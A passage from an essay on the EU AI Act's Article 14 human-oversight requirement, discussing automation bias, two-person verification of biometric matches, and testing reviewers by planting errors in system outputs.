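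Human approval alone would probably not satisfy Article 14. A reject button gives someone the power to override an output but doesn't help them understand the system or recognise a malfunction. A recruiter who approves a ranking of candidates without seeing the applications has the final say but no good way to judge the ranking. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important, given how little the second crew member added in the simulator.

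Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias. A company might argue that a paragraph in the manual and a training course achieve this, but Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong directives. Romeo and Conti, citing the legal scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich, write that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together.

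The requirement that oversight be effective gives regulators a basis for asking a company to plant errors in a sample of its system's outputs, as Qazi and colleagues did with diagnoses, and to report how many its staff caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. A company whose reviewers approved nearly all the planted errors would find it hard to argue that they were overseeing the system.
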